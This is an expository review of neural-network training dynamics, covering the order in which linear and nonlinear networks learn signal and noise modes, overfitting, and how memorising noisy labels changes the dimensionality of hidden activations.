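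$$M = \sum_\mu y^\mu (x^\mu)^{\top} = \sum_\alpha \hat s_\alpha\, u_\alpha v_\alpha^{\top}.$$

The right-hand side is the singular value decomposition of M. Each term is a mode, which pairs an input pattern v with an output pattern u, and the singular value ŝ is the strength of the link between them. If the network is learning the traits of animals, the strongest mode might separate birds from fish, and a much weaker one might separate robins from canaries.

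The network needs weights in both layers to express a mode. Let a be the mode's strength in the first layer and b its strength in the second. The product s = ab is then how much of the mode the network has learned so far, and training takes it towards ŝ. If the mode's weights start out aligned with the data in a suitable way, it evolves independently of all the others:

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(\hat s - ab), \qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt} = a\,(\hat s - ab).$$

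Here τ is the inverse of the learning rate and sets the unit of time. The first equation has a factor of b and the second a factor of a, so each layer learns the mode only as fast as the other layer's weight allows. Both weights stay near zero for a while and then speed each other up. If a and b start equal, with a small product ε, the solution and its inverse are

$$s(t) = \frac{\hat s}{1 + \left(\dfrac{\hat s}{\varepsilon} - 1\right)e^{-2\hat s t/\tau}}, \qquad t(s) = \frac{\tau}{2\hat s}\,\ln\frac{s\,(\hat s - \varepsilon)}{\varepsilon\,(\hat s - s)}.$$

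The learning curve is S-shaped. While s is small, it grows exponentially at the rate 2ŝ/τ, so a mode with twice the singular value grows at twice the rate and begins its steep rise in roughly half the time.

Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An Analytic Theory of Generalization Dynamics and Transfer Learning*, describe the result as a wave. At any moment, the network has learned the modes with large singular values almost completely and those with small ones hardly at all. The boundary between them moves down as training continues, and at time t it is at a singular value of around τ/t, times a slowly changing factor.

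This ordering requires the second layer. With the same inputs, a linear network with no hidden layer that starts from zero follows $s = \hat s\,(1 - e^{-t/\tau})$, so it is halfway through learning every mode at the same time.

The exact solution requires the initial weights to line up with the data's modes. But in simulations, linear networks that started from small random weights also followed the formula closely. So did a network with smooth nonlinear units on the same task, although Saxe and colleagues caution that this agreement probably depends on the task.

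### A band of noise

We can tell which modes are noise only if we know the true function the network is supposed to learn. Lampinen and Ganguli therefore use a "teacher", a fixed linear network with only a few modes, to generate outputs for the training inputs. They add random errors to these outputs and train a second network, the "student", on the result. The student's test error measures how far its outputs on new inputs are from the teacher's noise-free outputs.

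The random errors also have modes. The singular values of a large matrix of independent random numbers fill a continuous band, which in Lampinen and Ganguli's units runs from $1-\sqrt{A}$ to $1+\sqrt{A}$, where A is the number of outputs divided by the number of inputs (at most 1). When there are as many outputs as inputs, the noise modes have singular values between 0 and 2.

A teacher mode of strength $\bar s$ stands out from this band only if

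$$\bar s > A^{1/4}.$$

Above this threshold, the training data contain a separate mode with the singular value

$$\hat s = \frac{\sqrt{(1+\bar s^2)(A+\bar s^2)}}{\bar s}.$$

When A = 1, the threshold is 1 and the formula reduces to $\hat s = \bar s + 1/\bar s$. The noise also tilts the mode's patterns away from the teacher's. Their overlap, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none, is $1 - 1/\bar s^2$. A teacher mode of 5 appears in the data at 5.2 with an overlap of 0.96, and a teacher mode of 1.5 appears at 2.17 with an overlap of 0.56. A teacher mode of 0.8 produces no separate mode. Its signal is still in the data, but it is spread so thinly over the noise modes that each is almost pure noise.

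The threshold depends on the amount of data, so a pattern that is lost in the noise of a small training set can be a usable signal in a larger one. For example, measuring every output four times and averaging the results would halve the random errors, and teacher modes down to 0.5 would stand out.

The damage done by a noise mode follows from the definition of the test error. For a student with modes of strength $s_\alpha$ and a teacher with modes of strength $\bar s_\beta$, it is

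$$\varepsilon_{\text{test}} = \frac{\sum_\alpha s_\alpha^2 \;-\; 2\sum_{\alpha,\beta} s_\alpha \bar s_\beta\, O_{\alpha\beta} \;+\; \sum_\beta \bar s_\beta^2}{\sum_\beta \bar s_\beta^2},$$

where $O_{\alpha\beta}$ is the overlap between two modes. Only the middle term can bring the error down, and it requires overlap with the teacher. A noise mode has none, so learning it adds its square, $s_\alpha^2$, to the numerator. Training error, by contrast, falls with every mode the student learns.

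The network learns the strong signal modes first, and both training and test error drop. It then starts to fit modes in the noise band, and the training error continues to fall while the test error rises. Lampinen and Ganguli simulated student networks with 100 inputs, 50 outputs and either one or three hidden layers. Their formulas matched the simulations very closely when the student's weights started aligned with the data. Students with random starting weights lagged behind, especially the deeper ones, but reached almost the same minimum test error.

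The same reasoning explains why networks take longer to fit random outputs. Replacing the outputs with random numbers of the same total variance spreads the variance that was concentrated in the teacher's modes across all modes. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and one teacher mode with a singular value of 2.62, the largest singular value in the data drops from 3 to about 2.07, so the training error starts to fall later.

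Some of the overfitting in this model happens in modes that carry signal. The teacher mode of 2.62 appears in the data at 3, but because its patterns are tilted, the student's test error is lowest if it stops learning the mode at 2.24. Training on to 3 raises the test error from 0.27 to 0.36, even though the student learns no new mode. Lampinen and Ganguli also give a procedure that does better than gradient descent stopped at the best time. It decomposes the training data directly, shrinks each mode that stands out to its best value and deletes the rest. The modes in the noise band are therefore dispensable in this model.

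### Counting directions in the model

These results concern the whole map from inputs to outputs, whereas dimensionality is a property of the hidden activations. A line of algebra that neither paper includes connects the two. When a = b in every mode, each layer holds the square root of the mode's strength, so the first layer has the form $W_1 = R\,D\,V^{\top}$. The columns of V are the input patterns, D is a diagonal matrix with entries $\sqrt{s_\alpha}$, and R is a rotation of the hidden space. If the inputs have the identity as their covariance matrix, the covariance of the hidden activations is

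$$C = W_1W_1^{\top} = R\,D^2R^{\top}.$$

The variances along the hidden layer's principal components are therefore the mode strengths $s_\alpha(t)$, and the threshold count at time $t$ is the number of modes whose strength exceeds θ.

Suppose every mode starts at 0.001, θ is 0.1, and time is measured in units of τ. The inverse formula then gives the time when each mode enters the count. A signal mode with a data singular value of 3 enters at about 0.77. Noise modes with singular values of 2, 1 and 0.5 enter at about 1.16, 2.35 and 4.83.

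The table applies the formulas to a network with 100 inputs, 100 hidden units and 100 outputs. It has that one signal mode and 99 noise modes, which are spread over the band from 0 to 2, as the theory predicts. A network that always outputs zero has a test error of 1.

| Time | Threshold count, θ = 0.1 | Participation ratio | Components for 99% of variance | Test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
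| 0 | 0 | 100 | 99 | 1.0 |
| 0.77 | 1 | 26 | 95 | 0.94 |
| 1.16 | 1 | 7 | 84 | 0.58 |
| 1.46 | 11 | 6 | 74 | 0.33 |
| 2.35 | 40 | 25 | 60 | 3.4 |
| 4.83 | 69 | 54 | 69 | 13 |

The threshold count rises slowly and then fast, as it did in Conv4, because the wave of learning passes through a gap before it reaches a dense band of noise modes. Growing activations also raise the count, since each mode's variance increases as the mode develops, but the new directions here really are noise.

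The test error is close to its lowest at 1.46, when ten noise directions have already entered the count. They add little error because most have barely passed 0.1, while the signal mode has grown from 0.8 to 2.0 since the first of them entered the count. Waleffe and Rekatsinas proposed something similar for Conv4's epochs two to five. In the linear model, new directions can be noise while an old direction produces all the improvement, but this doesn't establish that the same happened in Conv4.

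The participation ratio starts at 100 because all the modes begin equally weak, falls to 6 when the signal mode dominates, and climbs back to 54 as the noise modes catch up. If the network's activations only grew in scale, the ratio would not recover. The BERT experiment, in which local dimension fell sharply and then rose slowly as the validation loss increased, looks a little like this pattern. Saturation is a worse guide, since the number of components needed for 99% of the variance drops from 74 to 60 just as the test error rises sharply.

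The formula for C also holds for inputs the network has never seen, as long as their covariance is the identity. A noise mode comes from errors in the training outputs, but once the network has learned it, new inputs vary along it as much as the training inputs did. Noise directions could therefore cause late growth like ResNet-56's on test images, and comparing counts on training and test images might not reveal them.

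However, the linear theory can't explain the size of the rise in Conv4. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and a matrix with ten outputs has at most ten modes, so a linear network trained on CIFAR-10 from small weights could develop no more than ten strong directions in its hidden layer. Conv4's count passed 200. The other directions must depend on the nonlinear units, or on variation in the images that the convolutional layers pass along without having to learn it. Conv4's training labels also had no added errors, so the noise would have to be accidental patterns in the images.

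### When size protects a network

More modes might seem to mean more room for noise, which would make large networks the most prone to overfit. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, show that this is often wrong. They begin with a linear student that has no hidden layer, N weights and P training examples, and a teacher whose outputs contain random errors. The student's inputs vary more along some directions than others. Let $\lambda_i$ be the strength of the training inputs along direction i, $\sigma_w^2$ the variance of the teacher's weights and $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ that of the errors. If the student's weights start at zero, its test error is

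$$E(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\left[\sigma_w^2\,e^{-2\lambda_i t/\tau} + \frac{\sigma_\epsilon^2}{\lambda_i}\big(1-e^{-\lambda_i t/\tau}\big)^2\right] + \sigma_\epsilon^2.$$

As training proceeds, the first term in the brackets, the signal the student has yet to learn, shrinks, while the second, the noise it has fitted, grows. The student learns directions with a small λ last, and these harm generalisation most because fitting noise along a direction in which the inputs hardly vary takes a large weight. This is a second reason for a network to learn noise late, and it applies even without a hidden layer.

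When there are more weights than examples, many directions have a λ of exactly zero. No training example has any component along these directions, so the gradient along them is zero and the student never learns them. Advani and Saxe call them a frozen subspace. In the published version, Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020) point out that the freezing is easy to miss because nearly every individual weight still changes. It is visible only when the weights are viewed along the principal components of the inputs.

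Extra weights also raise the smallest non-zero λ, which for random inputs is about $(1-\sqrt{P/N})^2$, with $P$ examples and $N$ weights. When there are as many weights as examples, this λ can be arbitrarily small, so the noise term has no upper bound. With twice as many weights as examples, it is about 0.086, so the factor 1/λ is at most about 12. With ten times as many, the factor is at most about 2. Overtraining, the rise in test error after its minimum, is therefore worst when the number of weights matches the number of examples, and making the network smaller or larger reduces it.

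This protection works only if the weights start small, because those in the frozen subspace never change, and if the signal is strong relative to the noise. Overtraining arises only when training reuses examples. If training uses each example once, every step follows an unbiased estimate of how to improve on new data.

Advani and Saxe then simulated ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The teacher had 15 inputs and 30 hidden units and produced 300 training examples with as much noise as signal. The students had between 1 and 16,326 hidden units and a fixed, random first layer. Overtraining peaked at around 300 hidden units, where the number of trainable weights equalled the number of examples. When the researchers stopped training each student at its best point, the largest one did best. When they let training continue, the best size was about 60 units. With ten times as much signal as noise,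 large students generalised well even without early stopping. The main results also held when the researchers trained both layers. They held on MNIST images of sevens and nines too, though less distinctly because the runs were shorter.

The students with a fixed first layer show that overfitting does not require new directions in the hidden activations. Their hidden activations for a given input are the same at every epoch, so every measure of hidden dimensionality stays constant throughout training. Many of them still overfitted badly, because their output weights fitted the noise using weak directions that had been in the hidden layer from the start. Networks that train all their layers can do this too, so a flat dimensionality curve does not rule out overfitting.

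### Beyond linear networks

Lampinen and Ganguli repeated their teacher-student experiments with networks that used a variant of ReLU. The test error again fell in stages, levelled off and then rose, but the nonlinear networks began to overfit earlier than the linear ones, particularly when they were deep. The researchers suggest that this happens because noise modes can "stow away" on strong signal modes once the network has learned them. A noise mode may then be able to use weights that have already grown. Perpendicular modes in a linear network can't do this, so each noise mode has to grow from its own small start.

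If this is right, a network can fit some noise without adding directions to its activations, and directions that appeared early may also contain noise. The number of directions would start rising some time after overfitting had begun. Lampinen and Ganguli call this explanation likely but don't test it directly.

Some nonlinear networks also provably learn in steps. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have attention heads that use pairs of weight matrices to set how much each token draws on the others. In *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023) proved that, under simplifying assumptions, training alternates between long plateaus and sudden drops in the loss, and that each drop raises the rank of these weights by at most one. The proof assumes, among other things, that the starting weights are very small and that the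 matrices are zero except on the diagonal. It does not cover ReLU units or the cross-entropy loss.

Their experiments dropped these restrictions. They trained image transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, using Adam and cross-entropy. They subtracted the starting values from the products of the attention weights. The stable rank of the difference grew gradually during training but stayed low compared with that of the starting weights, and smaller starting weights made the steps clearer. But the experiments track changes in weights, and adding a low-rank change to weights that already have a high rank doesn't necessarily add directions to the activations. The experiments also don't separate steps that improve performance on new data from steps that only fit the training set.

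Evidence about activations themselves comes from self-supervised learning, in which a network trains without labels. One method, Barlow Twins, distorts each image in two ways and trains the network to produce similar outputs for both versions while keeping its output units uncorrelated. *On the stepwise nature of self-supervised learning* (2023) solves a linearised model of this method and finds that the outputs gain dimensions in steps, one at a time, starting with the strongest patterns. ResNets show similar steps. The network has no labels to memorise, so the new dimensions can't come from fitting wrong labels. The training objective also rewards new dimensions directly, because uncorrelated outputs require many dimensions. Each step can therefore reflect useful learning, and the linear theory links later steps to noise only when the weaker patterns are noise.

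The theory does not yet cover networks like Conv4. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) describes stepwise learning in ReLU networks with two layers of weights, but only when the training inputs are all perpendicular to one another. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists as an open problem whether deeper networks learn this way throughout training.

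Even in linear networks, the order of learning depends on the optimiser. Muon is a recent optimiser that roughly equalises the singular values of each weight update. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) examines an idealised version, called spectral gradient descent, in a linear network with two layers of weights. This method trains the network faster, but it learns all the modes at the same time instead of from strong to weak, because weak modes no longer get smaller updates. The paper also suggests that such networks may rely more on accidental features. In a network trained this way, the time at which a direction appeared would be weak evidence of whether it was signal.

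Directions learned early aren't guaranteed to be useful either. In *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026) calculated how a single step of gradient descent changes the hidden layers of a very wide linear network. Each layer gains one new component that follows the training outputs, including their errors. This component is 5 times as strong in the second layer as in the first, and 14 times as strong in the third. To test whether it helps, they fitted a regularised regression to the activations before and after the step. The step improved predictions when the inputs had one sufficiently strong direction that was closely related to the correct output. When the inputs varied equally in all directions, regression on the new activations couldn't outperform a well-tuned regression on the original ones. In every case, the step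 amplified noise along with signal.

### Learning and overfitting on separate clocks

In the linear model, the gap between learning and overfitting depends on how far the signal stands above the noise. In *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, Montanari and Urbani (2025) find a gap that depends on the network's width. Their network has m nonlinear hidden units. In the simplest case, the correct output depends on a single direction in the input space, and the training outputs contain random errors. Both layers train, and the output weights start small.

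Their analysis borrows methods from statistical physics and describes three periods:

- During a first period whose length doesn't depend on m, the network finds the relevant direction. Training and test error fall together.
- A long interval follows in which training error declines slowly and test error hardly changes.
- After a time proportional to m, the two errors part. Training error goes to zero and test error rises.

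The delay occurs because the network can't fit random errors until its output weights have become large, and these weights grow slowly. Doubling the width should therefore roughly double the time before overfitting begins. This comparison keeps the ratio of training examples to weights constant, so the wider network also has more data. The three periods come from an approximation that agrees well with simulations of real networks. Montanari and Urbani rigorously prove a weaker result, that the gap between training and test error remains small for times well below $m^{1/4}$.

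This gives a firmer basis for expecting nonlinear networks to learn noise late, but the signal modes don't stay in place while the noise modes grow, as they do in the linear wave. Montanari and Urbani find that the hidden units turn away from the relevant direction during the last period, which they call "feature unlearning", until their alignment with it is only of order $1/\sqrt m$.

Their results suggest how dimensionality would change, though they don't measure it. In the simplest version of the model, all the hidden units point along the relevant direction by the end of the first period, so the weighted sums they compute vary along one dimension. To fit the independent errors of many examples later, the units would presumably have to point in many different directions, which would raise the dimensionality. Larger activations could not cause this rise, because the model fixes the length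 of each hidden unit's incoming weights.

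## What happens when a network has to memorise wrong labels?

Wrong labels are a cleaner test of memorisation than the accidental patterns Conv4 may have learned, because researchers know exactly which images they mislabelled. If a network later gives those images their wrong labels, it has memorised them, since nothing it could learn from the other images leads to those answers.

Wrong labels can still carry a little signal, depending on how researchers choose them. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, replaced every training label in MNIST with an incorrect one. Test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because the network could learn from labels that were always wrong which digit an image did not show. Other researchers avoid this by drawing new labels from all the classes,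 which leaves some labels correct by chance. With ten classes, relabelling 40% of the images this way changes only 36% of the labels, as *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* points out. Noise rates from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

### Local dimension falls, then rises

Ma and colleagues trained a 5-layer convolutional network on MNIST and a 12-layer one on CIFAR-10, once with the correct labels and once with 40% of them wrong. During training, they tracked the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of activations in the second-to-last layer, which is estimated from each point's distances to its neighbours, and averaged it over 1,280 test images.

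With correct labels, LID fell while test accuracy rose, and both levelled off. With wrong labels, LID fell at first, though not as far, and then climbed steadily. Test accuracy rose and then dropped. The same pattern appeared in a 6-layer network trained on SVHN (photographed house numbers) and a 44-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 (100 classes). *A Simple yet Effective Baseline for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (Luo, Zhu and Pfister, 2019) reports that LID also fell and rose again on CIFAR-10 with 60% wrong labels, even with two existing methods for limiting the damage from label noise.

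This is stronger evidence than the Conv4 curve, because LID doesn't change when all the activations grow by the same factor, and the runs being compared differ only in their labels. But LID didn't rise late in training in the runs with correct labels, whereas Conv4's count did rise on correct labels. The difference may come from the measure, or from how far each network overfitted, since test accuracy in the correct-label runs stayed at its peak. Ma and colleagues expect LID would eventually rise in those runs as well if training went on for too long.

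They explain the rise by treating a mislabelled image as an outlier. Suppose a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog". Early in training, the network places it among other cats, where it has close neighbours. As the network fits the label, the photograph's activations move towards those of the dogs. Because the photograph still has a cat's features, it ends up at the edge of the dog cluster, where its neighbours are all about equally far away, and these nearly equal distances give it a high LID.

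The effect can be large. Suppose a point has 20 neighbours along a line, at distances of 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1. The LID estimate is about 1.1. If the point moves five units away along the same line, the distances run from 5.05 to 6 and the estimate rises to about 12, although every point still lies on one line. A rise in LID can therefore mean that points have become isolated rather than that the activations have spread into new directions.

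The outlier account is also incomplete, because it describes mislabelled training images, while the curves are measured on test images, which the network isn't trained to fit. The curves can rise only if memorising the training images also disturbs where the network places the test images.

### Acting on the rise

Ma and colleagues built a training method on this pattern and called it dimensionality-driven learning, or D2L. It works as follows:

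1. After each epoch, estimate LID from ten random batches of 128 training images, using 20 neighbours for each image. This adds 1–2% to the training time.
2. Once an initial window of epochs has passed, compare the latest LID with its average over the preceding window. If it is more than two standard deviations higher, memorisation has probably begun.
3. Return the network's weights to their values one epoch earlier.
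4. From then on, train on a mixture of the given label y and the network's own predicted label ŷ.

The mixture at epoch i of T is

$$y^* = \alpha_i\,y + (1-\alpha_i)\,\hat y, \qquad \alpha_i = \exp\left(-\frac{i}{T}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{LID}_i}{\min_{j<i}\mathrm{LID}_j}\right).$$

Halfway through training, the given label has a weight of 0.61 if LID equals its earlier minimum and 0.47 if LID is 50% above that minimum. Mixing in the network's predictions helps because at the turning point the network still assigns many mislabelled images to their true classes.

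The table gives test accuracy in per cent. "Forward correction" is an older method that adjusts the network's predictions using estimates of how often each class receives each wrong label.

| Images | Ordinary training, correct labels | D2L, correct labels | Ordinary training, 40% wrong | Forward correction, 40% wrong | D2L, 40% wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 99.2 | 99.3 | 68.5 | 94.9 | 98.5 |
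| SVHN | 90.1 | 90.3 | 62.9 | 79.1 | 82.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 89.4 | 73.5 | 82.8 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.2 | 68.6 | 42.9 | 51.3 | 52.0 |

D2L raised accuracy most on MNIST with 60% wrong labels, from 45.5% to 94.7%. It made almost no difference when the labels were correct.

A rise in LID can therefore signal memorisation, but I don't think these results show whether the extra dimensionality causes the harm. Once the mixing has begun, the weight on the given label keeps falling even if LID stays at its earlier minimum, reaching 0.37 in the last epoch, and Ma and colleagues did not test the same schedule without LID. Forward correction also comes within a point of D2L on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without measuring dimensionality. A low LID doesn't guarantee good generalisation either. With 60% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, another correction method kept LID low but had poor test accuracy, because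 the network had failed to fit even the useful patterns.

Luo and colleagues also aimed for low dimensionality, but instead of using LID during training, they added a penalty for giving different predictions to two randomly altered versions of the same image, such as two different crops. The penalty uses neither labels nor distances between images. On CIFAR-10 with 60% wrong labels, their network had the lowest LID of the methods they compared, including D2L, and a test error of 6.4% against D2L's 27.2%. Part of that gap comes from their stronger network, which also had a lower error with correct labels (3.8% against 10.6%). LID stayed low even though the penalty acts only on the network's predictions, so a low LID may be a by-product of resisting wrong labels rather than the reason for it.

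A penalty can also target memorisation more directly. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adds an output trained to predict random labels from the network's activations, and penalises the network more when those predictions are more successful. In an image transformer trained on ImageNet with 10% label noise, the penalty reduced accuracy on the wrong labels but left it high on the intact ones. Test accuracy was highest at a penalty strength that had this effect. Random labels are easier to fit when activations spread over many directions, so the penalty might also reduce dimensionality, but this experiment measured only accuracy.

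### Class clouds shrink in the last layers

In *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) found that memorisation makes dimensionality fall, which appears to contradict the LID result.

They randomly permuted half the labels in CIFAR-100 and trained VGG-16 without weight decay until it had memorised them. In each layer, they treated the activations for 50 images with the same label as one cloud, which they call a manifold. Their manifold dimension counts only the directions that matter for separating this cloud from the others. Imagine dividing the hundred classes into two random groups and placing a flat boundary between them. Each cloud touches the problem at an "anchor point", a weighted average of the points that fix the boundary's position. If the other clouds were arranged differently, the anchor point would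 move. The manifold dimension is

$$D_M = \big\langle (t\cdot\hat s)^2 \big\rangle,$$

where t is a random Gaussian vector that stands for one arrangement of the other clouds, ŝ is the unit vector towards the resulting anchor point, and the brackets denote an average over arrangements. For a ball in D dimensions, ŝ always lies along t, and the average is D. The manifold radius measures how far the anchor points lie from the cloud's centre. Clouds with a small dimension and radius are easier to separate.

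Stephenson and colleagues grouped the images with permuted labels in two ways, by the labels used in training and by their true classes. At the epoch with the best test accuracy, the clouds of activations for the true classes became smaller and lower-dimensional from layer to layer, as they did for the test images. The network had grouped these images by their true classes even though it was being trained to give them other labels. The clouds grouped by permuted label showed no sign of learning in any layer.

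By the end of training, the permuted-label clouds had shrunk sharply in dimension and radius, but only in the last few layers. In those layers, the true-class clouds had become harder to separate again. The early layers had hardly changed. A similar pattern appeared in AlexNet and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, though it was weaker in AlexNet, and in ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, where the network memorised only some of the wrong labels.

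The two studies measure different things, since LID describes the surroundings of one point, whatever its neighbours' labels, while manifold dimension describes a group of points chosen by label. The cloud of points labelled "dog" initially extends towards the mislabelled cats, trucks and ships. As the network memorises their labels, it moves them closer to the real dogs, and the cloud shrinks considerably in those directions. But a cat that has moved most of the way towards the dogs can still be an outlier there, as in the example of the point on a line, so the same move can shrink the "dog" cloud and raise the LID around the cat.

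The result also depends on which images are measured. Ma and colleagues used test images for their curves, while the falling manifold dimension comes from mislabelled training images grouped by their wrong labels. Stephenson and colleagues found that, after memorisation, the classes of test images were harder to separate in the last layers, which fits a rising LID. Memorisation can therefore both raise and lower measured dimensionality in the same network.

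### Rewinding a single layer

If the late layers do the memorising, restoring their earlier weights should undo it. Stephenson and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network for 1,000 epochs, then reset one layer to its weights from an earlier epoch and left the others unchanged. Resetting the last convolutional layer gave the network more than 90% of the test accuracy of the best early-stopped network, with the three dense layers after it still at their final weights.

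This is an intervention, so it is stronger evidence than a match in timing. It shows that the earlier layers still produce features good enough to classify new images after the network has memorised half its labels. It doesn't show that one layer holds all the memorised information, because memorisation may depend on several layers jointly, and changing any one of the later ones could then disrupt it. In ResNet-18, rewinding either of the last two layers had an effect, and the final layer worked best with its random starting weights. In AlexNet, rewinding the last layer recovered a good part of the lost accuracy.

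Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, place the damage even closer to the output. They compare two sets of activations, A and B, by asking whether close neighbours in A are also close in B. For each of N images, they find its nearest neighbour in A and look up that neighbour's rank by distance in B:

$$\Delta(A\to B) \approx \frac{2}{N}\,\big\langle \text{rank in } B \text{ of the nearest neighbour in } A \big\rangle.$$

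The "information imbalance" from one representation, A, to another, B, is near 0 if neighbourhoods in A predict those in B, and near 1 if the two are unrelated. The experiments used dense networks with one hidden layer on MNIST and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. In very wide networks, the last hidden layer had almost the same neighbourhoods whether or not some of the training labels were wrong, but the neighbourhoods in the class scores computed from that layer changed. Even networks trained on the same noisy labels produced different scores when they started from different random weights, and the differences grew with the noise.

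The last hidden layer is also where Ma and colleagues saw LID rise. If wrong labels barely change the neighbourhoods there, a large rise in LID would be surprising. It would still be possible, because distances can change while their order stays the same. Width could explain the difference. A very wide layer already has enough directions for the output weights to fit wrong labels, as in Advani and Saxe's networks with a fixed first layer. Training may therefore fit those labels without rearranging the layer's activations. Measuring LID at several widths would test this.

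Training on completely random labels changes a network's hidden layer and can make its activations less useful for predicting the correct labels. Umar and colleagues trained MNIST networks on random labels, then trained a new classifier on the hidden activations using the correct labels. It did worse on test images than a classifier trained on the activations of an untrained network with random weights.

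### Why correct labels usually come first

Stephenson and colleagues also explain why a network mostly ignores permuted labels at the start of training. Unlike the theory of noise modes, their argument doesn't assume a linear network, but it applies only near the starting weights.

Take the weight from unit β in the last hidden layer to the score for class c. Let φ(x) be the unit's activation for image x and $\bar\varphi$ its average over the training set. Let y(x) be 1 if the image has label c and 0 otherwise, and p(x) the probability that the network gives to class c. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then

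$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{c\beta}} = -\big\langle y(x)\,(\varphi(x)-\bar\varphi)\big\rangle + \big\langle p(x)\,(\varphi(x)-\bar\varphi)\big\rangle.$$

At the start of training, the network gives every class about the same probability. With p constant, the second term is an average of deviations from the mean, so it is zero. Only the first term remains, and it depends on whether images with the same label activate the unit similarly.

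Correctly labelled dogs share features, so their contributions add up, while the contributions of images that share only a random label largely cancel. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so permuting half the labels leaves each class with about 250 correctly labelled images and 250 randomly labelled ones. A unit's average activation over the 250 randomly labelled images typically differs from its overall average by 1/√250, or about 6%, of its standard deviation. If the 250 correctly labelled dogs activate the unit half a standard deviation more than average, their contribution is about eight times as large. This ratio grows with the size of the training set.

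The measured gradients were consistent with this argument. Early in training, the part of the gradient that depends on the labels was much larger for correctly labelled images than for permuted ones, and the two became comparable later. AlexNet's last two layers were a partial exception, since permuted images contributed substantially there from early on. The argument doesn't explain why memorisation happens mainly in the late layers. Stephenson and colleagues found that gradients did not fade before reaching the early layers, which could otherwise have explained this.

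*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) reports a similar result on a small artificial task with 100 training examples, each with a 10% chance of a flipped label. The paper separately tracks how strongly the network has learned the shared signal and each example's own noise. On the mislabelled examples, the network's memorisation of the noise gradually overtakes its learning of the signal.

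The order can also reverse, with networks fitting wrong labels before correct ones. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports this in small and large networks trained on arithmetic problems, with a wider gap when fewer answers were wrong. These networks used full-batch training, in which every step uses all the examples. The gradient argument may not apply to arithmetic, because problems with the same answer may share few simple features. However, a three-layer network trained in the same way on MNIST showed a similar order early in training, even though images of the same digit do share features. The proposed explanation is that each wrong label can produce a larger gradient than each correct one. Whatever the cause, we can't reliably tell whether something is noise from when a network learns it.

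### Dimension and network width

As networks get wider, test error often falls, rises to a peak and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. Wrong labels raise the peak, which tends to occur where the network is just large enough to fit all its training labels.

Stephenson and colleagues trained ResNet-18 at many widths on CIFAR-100 with 10% label noise. As width increased, the test error fell, rose and fell again, and so did the manifold dimension of the test classes at the end of training. The manifold radius and the correlation between class centres each changed in only one direction.

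They suggest that two effects compete. A wider layer has more directions for a class cloud to spread into, but it also has more room between clouds, so each cloud needs fewer directions at the boundary. They did not test this and call the mechanism an open problem. Umar and colleagues found a related double descent when they measured how well networks trained from different random starts agreed on which test images were neighbours. Agreement was lowest near the peak in test error and rose as the networks became wider still.

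### How memorisation disturbs new images

The outlier account has to explain why the activations of test images move when the network memorises training images. *Memorization-Dilation* (Nguyen, Levie and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation. A network tends to give similar images similar activations. To memorise that a particular cat is a "dog", it must give that cat activations far from those of similar-looking cats. This makes the network less consistent in general, so the activations of new cats spread out too.

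They tested this in networks with nine hidden layers of 2,048 units, using pairs of classes from four image collections and noise rates from 2.5% to 40%. Their measure of memorisation adds up how far the activations of each relabelled training image lie from the average test image of its true class. They call the spread of the test images dilation, and measure it as

$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_W\,\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big).$$

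Here K is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within classes, and $\Sigma_B^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the covariance between class averages. A small value means tight, well-separated clusters. The value approaches zero on the training images during neural collapse, when each class shrinks towards a point late in training.

The square root of dilation grew roughly in proportion to memorisation, as long as memorisation was not too large. Networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy fell on the same line as those trained with label smoothing, which softens the targets, here from 1 and 0 to 0.95 and 0.05. The smoothed networks memorised less, so they had lower dilation and nearly always had better test accuracy. Networks trained with squared error fell on a different line.

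In their main experiments, Nguyen and colleagues measured a layer with only two units, one for each class. Its activations could never occupy more than two dimensions, but the test images still spread out and accuracy fell. Wider versions of the layer gave similar trends. Memorisation can therefore damage the arrangement of new images without adding dimensions, and a global dimension count, such as the one for Conv4, might not show this damage.

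Nguyen and colleagues also prove that label smoothing leads to less dilation than cross-entropy when there is little label noise. The proof assumes the linear link between memorisation and dilation, so it isn't evidence for that link. It also covers only two classes and leaves out the memorisation of correctly labelled images.

### Changes before most labels are memorised

The most detailed recent test suggests that label noise changes the geometry of activations early in training. Sun, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of label noise. They measured local dimension by running PCA on neighbourhoods of ten points. At epochs 25 and 50, local dimension almost always rose with the noise level (rank correlation 0.946).

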